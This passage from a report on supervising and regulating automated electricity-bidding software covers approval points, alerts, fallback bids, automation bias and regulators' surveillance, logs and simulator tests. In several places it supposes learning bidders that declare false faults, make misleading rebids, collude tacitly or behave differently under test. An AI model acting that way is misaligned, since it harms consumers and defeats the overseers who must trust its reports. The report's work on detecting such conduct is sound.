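where p is the chance of an error, c is the chance that the reviewer catches it, and H is the harm it would cause. Suppose a routine rebid has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error that costs $1,000, and a reviewer catches half of these errors. The review saves $0.50 on average, while 30 seconds of work at $120 an hour costs $1. If a retrained bidder has a 5% chance of a flaw that costs $500,000, the same reviewer saves $12,500 on average, enough to pay for about 100 hours of work. A flaw in a strategy can affect thousands of bids, so checking the strategy once is worth more than checking a few of the bids.

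Some decisions need a person even if errors are rare. Software cannot determine from market data whether a profitable pattern is acceptable, and someone at the firm has to be accountable for the firm's statements to the system operator.

| Decision | Trigger | Evidence shown to the person | Available action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the objective | First training, or a change in contracts or portfolio | What earns a reward, how penalties count, and test bids under other objectives | Approve, change or reject it |
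| Releasing or retraining the bidder | Any new version | Test results and the bids that differ most from the current version's | Release it, limit its volume or keep the old version |
| Entering a market | A new product or a change in its rules | The product's duties and its links to markets the bidder already uses | Allow it, cap the volume or exclude the product |
| Declaring an outage or explaining a rebid | A fault, or a new kind of reason | Sensor readings, maintenance records and the data behind the rebid | Confirm, correct or withdraw the statement |
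| Bidding when the plant is indispensable | Forecast demand exceeds what all other plants can supply | The size of the gap, the plant's costs and the value of its stored energy | Approve the offer, lower its price or save energy for a worse hour |
| Judging an unexpected profitable pattern | Profit that forecasts and known strategies do not explain | Bids, inputs and profits over many days | Allow it, restrict it or return to an earlier version |

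A person should choose the bidding software's objective, because that choice can determine whether the software exercises market power. If a company owns a battery and several gas plants, it can reward the software for the battery's profit or for the profit of the whole portfolio. Under the second objective, the software can earn a higher reward by holding the battery back so that the gas plants earn more. The person who chooses the objective should understand this consequence, and should also decide whether the software treats a fine as an ordinary cost.

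A retrained model should get the same review as a first release, because it may bid quite differently even if its name hasn't changed. The firm can run it alongside the current version for two weeks without submitting its bids. That covers 4,032 five-minute intervals, too many for a person to read, but a reviewer who spent five minutes on each of the 50 largest differences between the two versions' bids would finish in just over four hours. Software that keeps learning while it trades has no natural point for approval. The firm can create one by freezing the version that trades and training a copy, which a person reviews before it replaces the frozen version.

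Participants in an exercise run by Ofgem, the British energy regulator, gave similar advice about investment decisions (*AI Reg Lab*, 2026). They wanted more scrutiny of higher-stakes decisions and would not rely on a recommendation that nobody could explain or challenge. Applied to bidding, their advice supports spending time on releases rather than routine rebids, though the exercise did not cover trading.

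Software and people should divide the work of making statements to the system operator. If a sensor detects a fault at 3 am, the software should reduce the battery's offer at once, because the battery can no longer supply the power offered. A person can then confirm the outage within, say, 15 minutes. This arrangement is safe only if the automatic reduction depends on equipment that the bidder cannot influence. Otherwise the software could learn to declare faults whenever delivery became expensive.

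A person can approve the reason the software gives for a rebid after each type of event, then check a sample of rebids. The AER suggests recording the trigger and threshold for an automated rebid, and would accept system logs as the required record if they capture the inputs, decision logic and output. A log can show that a forecast changed before a rebid, but someone still has to check that the change was the real reason.

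An indispensable plant is usually easier to handle because forecasts give some warning. In the earlier example with 900 MW of demand and no battery, the coal plant had to supply at least 300 MW. If a 3 pm forecast shows this for the evening peak, a person has several hours to approve an offer range. The software can still adjust the offer within that range as conditions change.

### From an alert to a decision

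An unexpected pattern is harder to supervise because nobody has written a rule for it. Alerts on single bids would quickly overwhelm a supervisor. A detector that wrongly flagged 2% of 3,168 daily offers would raise about 63 false alarms a day, which would take more than ten hours to review at ten minutes each. A program that looks for patterns over several weeks can raise fewer alerts with better evidence.

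Suppose a learning bidder offers 100 MW at $100 for 7 pm each day. At 2 am, a monitoring program checks the last 20 evenings and finds that the bidder raised its price in the final 15 minutes of bidding on 18 of them. A new forecast or plant failure could explain six of these rises but not the other 12. The firm's threshold is three unexplained rises, so the program sends an alert. It also blocks further late rises unless the forecast has changed, but leaves the rest of the strategy running.

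At 8.30 am, the supervisor opens the alert. The screen shows the early and final offers for each evening, the forecasts at both times, the stored energy and the reason submitted to the market operator. It also shows an estimate that the unexplained changes earned $36,000 more than leaving the offers in place would have. Plant staff confirm that the battery had no technical problem on those evenings.

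A developer then reruns the 12 decisions with the earlier forecast, and the software still raises its price in 11 of them. Market data show that slow-starting gas plants tended to stay off when the cheap offer remained in place all afternoon, which may explain the profit. Twenty evenings are too few to prove that the offer caused this, and they don't show that anyone intended to mislead rivals. But the supervisor now knows that the cheap offer doesn't reliably show what the battery will do.

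By 11 am, the supervisor returns the battery to an earlier version of the software, which made one unexplained change in 20 evenings. This leaves time before the next day's initial offer is due at 12.30 pm and before the evening peak. The supervisor also saves the logs and asks the compliance team to check the reasons already submitted. If the reruns had shown that forecasts caused the changes, the supervisor could have lifted the restriction and recorded the explanation for future alerts.

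### Why stopping the software can do harm

In the alert example, switching off the bidder would have removed 100 MW from the evening market. The first example, in which a 100 MW battery joined a wind farm, a coal plant and a gas plant, shows the possible effects of losing that much supply. At 780 MW of demand, the battery's $100 offer saved buyers $31,200 an hour, and they would lose that saving if the battery stopped bidding. At 1,050 MW of demand, the other three plants could supply only 1,000 MW, leaving the grid 50 MW short.

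A "stop" command can mean different things in different systems. If the software only stops sending bids, its old offers may remain valid, and a battery may keep selling at a price that no longer makes sense. Withdrawing every offer avoids that but may break a commitment to supply reserve. In Europe, a firm that has sold energy in the day-ahead market must still deliver it, buy it back or pay the imbalance price. Disconnecting the battery should be reserved for electrical faults, because it stops useful delivery along with the bad bids.

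Two vendors dominate battery bidding in Australia, so one vendor's stop switch could affect many plants at once. If a vendor stopped bidding for all its clients during an evening peak, the shortage could be worse than the error that prompted the halt. Restricting the faulty function or moving plants to a fallback bid in groups would be safer, unless every client was making the same dangerous bid.

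A fallback bid should first meet existing commitments and then offer the remaining energy at a price that keeps it for the hours when it is most valuable. Consider a battery with 120 MWh stored at 5 pm and a commitment to provide 20 MW of reserve for an hour. The operator sets aside 20 MWh, which leaves 100 MWh, enough for 50 MW over two hours. A simple forecast gives these prices:

| Hour starting | 5 pm | 6 pm | 7 pm | 8 pm | 9 pm |
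|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast price per MWh | $110 | $140 | $300 | $160 | $90 |

Offering 50 MW from the battery at $150 would sell its power in the two most expensive hours if the forecast is right. A price of $20 would empty the battery too early, while $5,000 would withhold it from the market. If the forecast feed has failed, the program can use the previous day's prices. The firm should test this fallback before release and set an expiry time, because a sensible price may become a poor one by the next day.

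A gas plant needs a different fallback because shutting it down may make it unavailable for hours. Its operator may have to keep it at minimum output while somebody investigates. Any supervisor on duty should be able to switch to the fallback without asking a trading manager. Returning to the learned strategy is less urgent, so the firm can require approval from a second person.

The Finnish producers faced a version of the same problem. The erroneous sale had displaced their offers, and on price alone it would have made sense to shut down. Fingrid's *Electricity market disruption over, production and consumption in balance* (2023) describes the bid as a threat to system stability and reports that producers kept their capacity available. With an automated bidder that shut its plant in response to the auction result, a person would have needed to recognise that the price was false.

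### How well people supervise automated decisions

A person with the right information may still accept a bad recommendation because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

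| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the right answer less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. This suggests a senior trader would be a better reviewer than a junior one, but not a reliable final check.

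Combining people with AI does not reliably produce better decisions in other fields either. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, the combination performed worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. A supervisor is therefore most useful for questions that people answer better than the AI, such as whether an outage is real or what a market rule is for. A supervisor who second-guesses thousands of price forecasts is likely to make them worse.

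Rare errors are also hard to catch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find objects in images. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A supervisor who sees hundreds of harmless alerts may similarly stop expecting a real problem.

The radiology evidence applies only partly to bidding. The radiologists judged one image at a time, and the researchers knew the correct answer. A trader often cannot tell whether a bid was good even after delivery, because a forecast made in good faith can be wrong and a harmful bid can make money. That probably makes bad strategies harder to notice. But a trading firm can calculate limits, compare versions and reconstruct decisions from logs, which gives its supervisors help that the radiologists did not have. The Finnish stand-in's reliance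 on a faulty forecast resembles automation bias, but the public record does not show what the trader saw or considered.

A firm can measure how well its supervisors detect faults by inserting known ones into a test system. If they catch 12 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 60%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be between about 36% and 81%. The firm can also ask supervisors to record their judgement before they see the software's recommendation. This takes longer, so it suits releases and suspicious patterns better than routine bids.

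### When the supervisor shares the profit

Noticing a harmful strategy only helps if the supervisor is willing to stop it. Suppose a strategy earns $50,000 a month and the supervisor receives 5% of trading profit as a bonus. Stopping the strategy would cost the supervisor $2,500 a month. If there is a 2% chance each month that a regulator discovers it, and discovery would cost the supervisor $100,000 in lost income, the expected loss from leaving it running is $2,000 a month, so the supervisor is on average $500 a month better off not stopping it.

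The firm, however, faces a $5 million penalty. At the same 2% chance, its expected loss is $100,000 a month, twice what the strategy earns. So a bonus can lead a supervisor to protect a strategy that even an owner who cared only about profit would want to stop. The owner may also have trouble finding out, because the supervisor has the evidence and a reason to describe the pattern as ordinary trading skill.

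Moving the supervisor out of the trading team and removing the profit-based bonus would reduce this conflict. But if only missed violations can harm the supervisor's career, stopping the software becomes the supervisor's safest choice, even when that harms consumers. The firm should therefore also count unnecessary stops and missed deliveries when it judges the supervisor's work. Delaying traders' bonuses would help too, since a suspicious pattern may take months to emerge.

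### When another firm places the bids

Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave, so the owner of a single battery may prefer to pay a bidding company. The AER still holds the owner responsible for compliance, and says a bidding company involved in a breach may also be liable. It considers bids riskier if they go directly to the market operator and the owner cannot verify or adjust them.

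To supervise bidding software, an owner needs access to the bids and logs, notice of new versions and someone to call when the system fails, not just a monthly profit statement. The AER's guidance recommends examining a provider's practices before signing a contract, tailoring the software to the plant, auditing its use and preparing for technical failures. The owner also needs staff who understand the strategy and can be reached during the evening peak, because the power to override is of little use without them.

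Checking each plant separately can also miss coordination among plants that use the same company to set their prices. In Denmark, 46 heat-and-power plants and three plants that provide balancing power let the company Effekthandel set their prices in auctions for reserve. The competition authority ruled in 2023 that they had illegally coordinated prices and bids from September 2019 until at least August 2022 to raise reserve prices. An appeals body upheld the decision in 2024, and a court found the agreements unlawful in six test cases in 2025. The state-owned grid operator, Energinet, is now seeking about 150 million kroner for its losses, according to B.T.'s *Energinet kræver erstatning efter kraftvarmeværkers priskoordinering* (2026).

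The Danish case involved an agreement between companies, and there is no evidence that an algorithm devised it. Shared software could still create a similar problem if it considered one client's profit when bidding for another. Eschenbaum's findings suggest that some Australian systems may do this. A battery owner that sees only its own bids cannot easily detect it. The AER expects each firm's bids to reflect its own equipment, portfolio and commercial aims. To check this, an auditor could run the vendor's software twice with the same battery and market data, changing only which other plants the vendor serves. If the bid changes, the owner should ask whether the software is considering other clients' profits.

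## What do regulators require of firms, and how do they check?

A battery owner's contract can require a test of the vendor's software, but in most countries no law requires one. The European Union has binding rules specifically for trading algorithms. Australia, the United States and Great Britain apply their general market rules to software and add guidance on how to comply.

| | European Union | Australia | United States | Great Britain |
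|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Firms that trade wholesale energy by algorithm | Firms that bid in the NEM, and their software providers | Firms that use AI to trade in FERC-regulated markets | Firms that use AI in the energy sector |
| Controls | Binding: limits, testing and plans for failures | Guidance: vet providers, audit them and prepare for failures | Guidance: back-tests, audits and staff training | Guidance: governance and risk management |
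| Human oversight | Binding duty to monitor systems, but not to approve bids | Guidance: be able to verify and adjust bids | Guidance: monitor the AI | Guidance: more oversight for higher-risk uses |
| Records | Binding: enough for the regulator to check compliance | Binding for late rebids, with guidance on what to log | Binding for trade data, with guidance to keep prompts and instructions | No separate duty for bidding software |
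| Notification | Binding: tell the national regulator and ACER | None specific to algorithms | None specific to algorithms | None specific to algorithms |
| Sanctions | Penalties under national law | Civil penalties for breaking market rules | Civil penalties and repayment of profits for breaking market rules | Fines for manipulation or breaking a licence condition |

A firm in the last three columns cannot be fined just for ignoring the guidance. But if its software breaks a market rule, investigators will probably ask why the firm did less than the regulator recommended.

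### Europe's duties for trading algorithms

REMIT, the EU's regulation on wholesale energy markets, had no separate rules for algorithms until an amendment took effect in May 2024. The new Article 5a closely follows the EU's rules for financial markets. A firm that trades by algorithm must set trading limits, prevent erroneous orders, test and monitor its systems, and plan for their failure. Its controls must also make sure the software complies with REMIT's ban on manipulation and with the exchange's rules.

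The firm must notify the regulator in the country where it is registered and ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, but it does not need their approval to start trading. The national regulator can later ask for a description of the firm's strategies, its trading limits, its main controls and the tests it has run. The firm must keep records good enough to answer such a request.

These duties apply if an algorithm automatically sets some part of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with "limited human intervention or no such intervention at all". Software that only passes orders to an exchange doesn't count. The regulation gives no number for "limited", so it's unclear whether the duties apply to some common arrangements. For example, if software prepares 500 bids an hour and a trader clicks to approve each one, the trader takes part in every bid but has an average of 7.2 seconds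 to look at it.

Under the financial rules that correspond to Article 5a, human intervention counts as limited if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of generating or executing orders, following preset parameters. That interpretation does not bind energy regulators, but REMIT's definition uses nearly the same words as the financial one, so a firm that relied on a click to escape Article 5a would be taking a risk. The duties would also be very easy to avoid if a click were enough. ACER can publish guidance on REMIT's definitions, but the regulation makes this guidance non-binding, so national regulators and courts have the final word.

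The test can also miss serious errors. A human trader sent the Finnish bid of November 2023, so Article 5a might not have covered it even if it had been in force. A simple limit on order size would have stopped that bid, and firms have good reason to apply the same limit to manual orders.

Article 5a sets the same requirements for a fixed rule and a neural network, which makes it simple to apply but less well suited to bidding software that learns. If a regulator asks for a description of the strategy in March and the firm retrains the software in April, the description may no longer be accurate. The regulator can ask again, but Article 5a does not require the firm to report each new version.

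### Is a bidding agent high-risk under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act has a more detailed article on human oversight, but the article applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. For electricity, the Act's list of high-risk uses covers AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating the supply, but the list does not include trading.

An ordinary bidding agent is probably not high-risk under the Act. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, and gives water-pressure monitors as an example. A bidding agent decides what to sell, while other equipment and the system operator protect the grid. There is some room for argument, because the Act's definition of a safety component includes one whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A bidder that sold thousands of megawatts by mistake could contribute to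 a power shortage, as nearly happened in Finland. Software that also runs a battery's protection against overheating could be high-risk.

If the oversight article did apply, the people in charge of the software would have to be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and bring it to a stop in a safe state. For a battery, stopping safely would mean switching to a tested fallback bid.

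These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For now, Article 5a of REMIT matters more to European bidders. It also covers programs that only follow rules written by people, which the AI Act leaves out because it does not define them as AI systems.

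### The Australian bulletin

The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) bulletin on auto-bidding uses a definition close to the European one, but it refers to an algorithm "with a pre-defined set of instructions or rules". This wording fits fixed rules and optimisers well, but it fits learning bidders less well because they develop their rules in training. The difference probably doesn't exempt any firm from its duties, because the National Electricity Rules apply however a firm makes its bids.

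Those rules are binding and require, for example, that a plant be able to comply with its bid at all times. The AER states that the bulletin has no legal force. The bulletin's suggestions on records will become binding only if the AER amends its guideline on rebidding and technical parameters.

The AER wants an owner's contract with an outside provider to ensure that the provider's processes are compliant. The provider should also update those processes when the law or the AER's guidance changes. If a new rule took effect on 1 July and the provider's update arrived two weeks late, the software would bid under the old rule for 4,032 five-minute intervals. A contract could require the provider to switch to a simpler bid until the update arrives, or give the owner the right to do so.

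The AER suggests that firms keep records of the instructions behind an automated rebid, including any standing instructions to a provider. For example, a battery owner might tell a provider to keep 40% of the battery's energy until 7 pm unless the price passes $1,000 per MWh. Without a record of that instruction, an investigator who sees the battery hold back at $900 cannot tell whether that decision came from the owner or the software.

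System logs can serve as the record, but they must include the decision logic. For a bidding system that learns, that logic may be a network of several thousand numbers, which a firm could store without being able to explain any of the system's decisions. Keeping a working copy of each version would be more useful, because an investigator could then rerun its decisions.

The bulletin appeared during a wider debate about the market's design. An independent panel led by economist Tim Nelson reviewed the NEM's wholesale settings for Australia's energy ministers and delivered its final report in December 2025. The AER does not cite that review in the bulletin, which relies only on existing rules. In a 2026 submission to the Australian government, Fluence argued against new rules for bidding software, so binding requirements were evidently still under discussion.

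### The American guidance

FERC's enforcement staff published their first guidance on AI in energy trading on 19 November 2026, in FERC's twentieth annual enforcement report. Baker Botts describes four recommendations, the first of which is to back-test and audit AI-generated strategies regularly, not just before release. Back-tests help a firm find manipulative inputs, and a later audit confirms that the firm has fixed the problem.

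Staff also recommend telling all traders and other personnel that market rules still apply when AI is involved. Training should cover the risks of AI and make clear that the firm is responsible for manipulation even if the software directed the trades. This training is inexpensive and removes the excuse of not knowing the rules, but it doesn't affect what the software learns.

A more demanding recommendation is that firms train the models themselves to recognise and avoid manipulation, for example with trade data from past settlements and enforcement actions. Such data is scarce. It also shows how to carry out past schemes, so the firm has to attach a penalty to each example and then test whether the model avoids the pattern.

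Firms should also keep the prompts and instructions they use to train AI. Baker Botts notes that these may count as trade data, which some sellers must already keep for five years. The word "prompts" suggests that staff had language models in mind. Reinforcement-learning software may have no prompts. Its closest equivalents are the reward formula, the list of permitted actions and the training data. An investigator would need these to work out what the firm had set the software to do.

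Staff's last concern is accidental misuse of information. FERC's standards of conduct forbid a company that owns power lines to favour its own trading arm. Suppose one AI assistant serves both businesses. An engineer gives it the date of a planned line outage, and a trader later asks it where prices are likely to rise. If the assistant uses that date in its answer, the company may have broken the standards without anyone deciding to share the information.

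These practices are not binding. Enforcement staff write these reports, and FERC's *2025 Report on Enforcement* (2025) carried a notice that its views do not necessarily reflect the Commission's. Baker Botts still advises every energy trading company under FERC's jurisdiction to consider adopting the practices or to decide that they don't apply, because a company that does neither could appear to have an inadequate compliance programme if it is investigated. Small firms may find it hard to distinguish this advice from an obligation.

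### British guidance and the Yu review

Great Britain kept its own version of REMIT after leaving the EU, so the ban on manipulation still applies there, but the EU's later duties for trading algorithms do not. Ofgem has instead relied on voluntary guidance for AI. The current edition, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), says that rapid advances in AI have made good governance and risk management more important.

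Ofgem has also been working on AI assurance, which means producing evidence that a system behaves as its developer claims. After a call for input, it began consulting on whether to introduce good practice guidance (*Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*). Frontier Economics' *Response to Ofgem's Call for Input on AI Assurance* (2026) lists trading among the activities that AI could improve, but describes some uses of AI as higher risk. For a bidder, useful evidence might include the results of adversarial tests and a record of blocked bids. The guidance, if introduced, would not oblige firms to produce such evidence.

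Ofgem's AI lab produced similar findings. *Ofgem AI Reg Lab*, a summary by the Association of Meter Operators, a trade body, reports that higher-risk uses need more validation and human oversight, and that firms should examine the outcomes of decisions as well as a model's performance. This is good advice for trading, where software can forecast prices very accurately and use the forecasts to exploit a market rule.

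An independent review led in 2026 by Lucy Yu, the UK government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, could lead to binding rules. Its recommendations cover four areas, and the one most relevant to automated bidders is clear governance as AI becomes more autonomous. The government plans to respond mainly through an AI for Clean Energy Strategy, which may include changes to funding, legislation or regulation. It also acknowledges that many existing frameworks were designed for software that does not change and fit adaptive AI poorly.

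The review's evidence offers limited support for conclusions about market monitoring. The review drew on over 80 survey responses, four roundtables and more than 40 interviews with experts (Yu, 2026, *Interim AI Adoption Plan*). These sources can reveal what firms and engineers worry about, but showing how bidding algorithms behave takes bid data or tests of the software. The review also focuses on AI in electricity networks, where the owner of a power line has a different incentive from a trader who profits from congestion. A proposal for monitoring bidders would need its own evidence, including a trial on British bids.

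### From a bid to an investigation

Inspectors never visit most firms, so regulators depend on data to decide where to look. FERC has access to an unusually broad range of data, much of it confidential. National Law Review's *FERC Rescinds the Longstanding Western Electricity Coordinating Council's Soft Price Cap* (2026) lists trading data from the Intercontinental Exchange, large traders' financial positions, data from the organised electricity markets, schedules for power moving between regions, and quarterly sales reports.

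The financial positions matter because a trade that loses money can raise the value of a trader's other positions. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 MWh a day at a loss of $5 per MWh, and the purchases push the price up by $1. The trader loses $5,000 on the electricity. If the trader also holds a financial contract that gains $1 on each of 20,000 MWh, the contract earns $20,000 and the combined profit is $15,000. The electricity market's records show only the loss, so only someone who can also see the financial records can find the reason for the purchases.

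Automated screens search the data for patterns of this kind. FERC staff also look for market power by combining 35 statistical indicators across 59 regions and trading hubs, and reviewed over 2.7 million transactions this way in fiscal 2025. Checking each indicator separately in each region or hub would take 2,065 tests. If each test gave a false alarm 1% of the time, every round would produce about 21 false alarms. Combining the indicators reduces that number, but a person still has to find out whether a plant failure, the weather or fuel prices explain the remaining alarms.

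Crowell's *What 2025 Enforcement Actions Show* explains that FERC's analysts also screen more intensively during high prices or extreme weather, when they may request information from the exchange or market participants and try new screening methods.

If an analyst cannot explain a pattern, staff open a more detailed inquiry. They may then refer the matter to FERC's investigators, who can demand documents and testimony. The investigators are likely to be the first people outside the firm to see the software's reward formula or test results. FERC also requires the market monitors to refer suspected violations. Complaints from rivals, as in the Powhatan case, and reports by the firms themselves also start investigations.

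In Europe, firms report their orders and trades to ACER, which screens them and alerts national regulators. Exchanges must also report suspicious orders. National regulators do the investigating, so several may need to cooperate when a strategy spans several countries.

Screens for known patterns cannot find a manipulative strategy that nobody has described. A regulator can search for unusual profits instead, but this works less well when many plants share a vendor. Suppose ten similar batteries normally earn $20 per MWh. If one starts earning $45, it stands out. If the vendor gives the same strategy to eight of the ten, $45 becomes the normal figure and the other two look unusual. To detect the strategy, the regulator would have to compare the batteries' profits with what they should have earned given prices and their physical limits, and not only with each other.

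### What the surveillance figures can show

In fiscal 2025, FERC's electricity screens led to 1,920 reviews, 36 inquiries and 10 referrals to investigators, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Releases Enforcement Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). About one review in 53 became an inquiry. For natural gas, FERC reported about 1,780 reviews and 24 inquiries, but only one referral.

These numbers describe the analysts' work and don't measure how much manipulation the screens missed. If the screens found 10 firms manipulating the market, FERC would report 10 referrals whether 12 firms had done so or 200. More referrals could mean more manipulation, better screens or a lower threshold for referring a case, and a referral is only a suspicion. Across all sources of cases, FERC's investigators opened 24 investigations that year and closed 17 without action.

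Public enforcement figures also lag behind conduct in the market. Terra-Gen's settlement came almost six years after its conduct began. A learning bidder that started exploiting a rule in 2025 might not appear in them until the end of the decade.

A regulator could estimate what its screens miss by adding invented schemes to real data and counting how many the analysts find. The test would cover only schemes that somebody had thought of. Another method, which biologists use to count animals, compares two independent searches. If screens find n₁ schemes, market monitors find n₂ and m schemes appear on both lists, the estimated total is

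n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the screens find 10 schemes, the monitors find 12, and four are on both lists. The estimated total is 10 × 12 ÷ 4, or 30. The two searches together found 18, so about 12 went unnoticed. The estimate would probably be too low, because an obvious scheme is likely to be on both lists and a subtle one on neither. With numbers this small, it would also be very uncertain. The public would still learn more from it than from a count of reviews.

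The missing number matters because regulators are starting to rely on surveillance in place of other protections. In February 2026, FERC abolished a soft price cap in the western United States that had required sellers to justify prices above $1,000 per MWh. According to National Law Review, FERC's reasons included its improved monitoring and enforcement, the growth of organised markets and the burden of the cap. Monitoring has improved since FERC introduced the cap in 2002, but it is unknown whether it catches enough to replace a rule that applied to every sale above $1,000 per MWh.

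### Code, logs and tests

Regulators can see from bids what the software did. To find out why, they have three main options: ask for its code, ask for logs of its decisions, or run it themselves.

Inspecting code is most useful for checking what objective a developer gave the software. A regulator could see directly whether a vendor's optimiser gives weight to other clients' profits, which Eschenbaum had to infer from bids. For a learning bidder, the regulator could also read the reward formula and the permitted actions, but not the learned strategy. Few regulators employ people who can review such systems, and a leaked copy of the code would be valuable to the vendor's rivals.

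Logs cost little to store. If each of the 79 million offers in Australia's market in 2025 needed 100 kilobytes of records, the whole year would take up 7.9 terabytes, which fits on one large disk. Reading the logs is the expensive part, so a regulator would normally request them for a few suspicious days, after a screening test had flagged those days.

The firm writes its own logs, so a regulator also needs protection against false ones. It can compare the time and content of each logged bid with what the system operator received, but it cannot check the logged reason that way. One remedy is to require the firm to deposit a digital fingerprint of each log with the regulator every day. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if anyone edits a single entry. The firm can keep the log itself confidential until there is an investigation, when the regulator can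 use the fingerprint to prove whether the log is the original.

A regulator can test bidding software in its own simulator without seeing the code or trusting the firm's logs. It sends the software a series of market situations and records the bids. To check for inc-dec gaming, it could use the developers' test, with and without a profitable buyback. To check for tacit collusion, it could use the researchers' forced undercut. This kind of testing works on any kind of bidder, and the software could stay on the vendor's own computers.

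Bidding software may behave differently in a test than in the market, even if nobody designed it to cheat. For example, if the simulator's forecasts are always right, software that has learned to respond to forecast errors won't show that behavior. Vendors may also train their software on the test once they know what is in it, so the regulator would have to keep some scenarios secret and change them. A pass also applies only to the version tested.

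If the regulator tested each of the 11 Australian systems twice a year at an assumed $50,000 per test, the tests would cost $1.1 million a year. They would pay for themselves if they prevented a fifth of the $5.5 million a year that Eschenbaum attributes to shared software. This is a rough estimate, and building an accurate simulator would cost extra. But testing 11 systems is feasible for a regulator that cannot review 79 million offers.

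Britain could try this on a small scale. According to the UK government, Ofgem is already developing a technical sandbox alongside its AI lab. The government presents both as ways to help firms adopt AI. Looking for manipulation would be a new purpose, and firms might be less willing to submit their software if the results could lead to a fine. A regulator could promise not to penalise faults that a firm finds and fixes during voluntary tests, while keeping the power to order a test when it sees a suspicious pattern.

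The Australian Energy Regulator uses AI for some of its data analysis and says that the tools do not make decisions or act on its behalf. Leaving decisions to people seems right for surveillance, where a false accusation can cost a firm years of legal fees.

### Who should see the data?

A regulator can collect detailed data without publishing them. The case for secrecy is that sellers who see each other's bids can detect undercutting sooner. In the earlier game with two plants, if the rival notices only after k hours, the extra profit from undercutting lasts k hours and the high price can hold only when

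γᵏ ≥ 1/2

For software with a discount factor γ of 0.9, a delay of seven hours is enough to make undercutting profitable. At 0.99, the delay must be 69 hours. An owner who values money 10% less for each year of waiting would need a delay of more than six years.

So delaying the release of bids by a few days might disrupt some learning bidders but would do little to stop patient people. A delay also works only where bidders can't detect undercutting from prices. In that game, the undercut plant stops selling at once, so its bidder notices without any published data. On a large grid with changing wind and congestion, individual bids are harder to infer, so a delay is more useful.

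Secrecy has drawbacks too. Australia publishes individual bids, which allowed Eschenbaum to link the publication of batteries' stored energy to better bids and to more closely timed rebids by batteries with the same vendor. If only regulators had the data, nobody else could have found this pattern or checked the regulators' conclusions.

A reasonable compromise is to give regulators everything immediately, publish the forecasts and network limits that bidders need, and release individual bids after a delay. Approved researchers could see the bids earlier if they agreed to keep them confidential. A regulator could test how long the delay should be by changing it in one region and comparing the bids there with those elsewhere.

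### Has any case turned on a learning bidder?

None of the best-documented cases did. The JPMorgan, Powhatan, Terra-Gen and Kinect cases were about what people had done, and the Hornsdale case was about what a battery could deliver.

A case of that kind could be hard to recognise from outside. FERC publishes summaries of investigations it closes without action, but removes the names of firms and individuals. A settlement has to describe the conduct, but not necessarily the software behind it. Many rules also allow a regulator to win without asking how a bid was made, as in the Hornsdale case, so the case may never address whether the offer came from a trader, an optimiser or a learning bidder.
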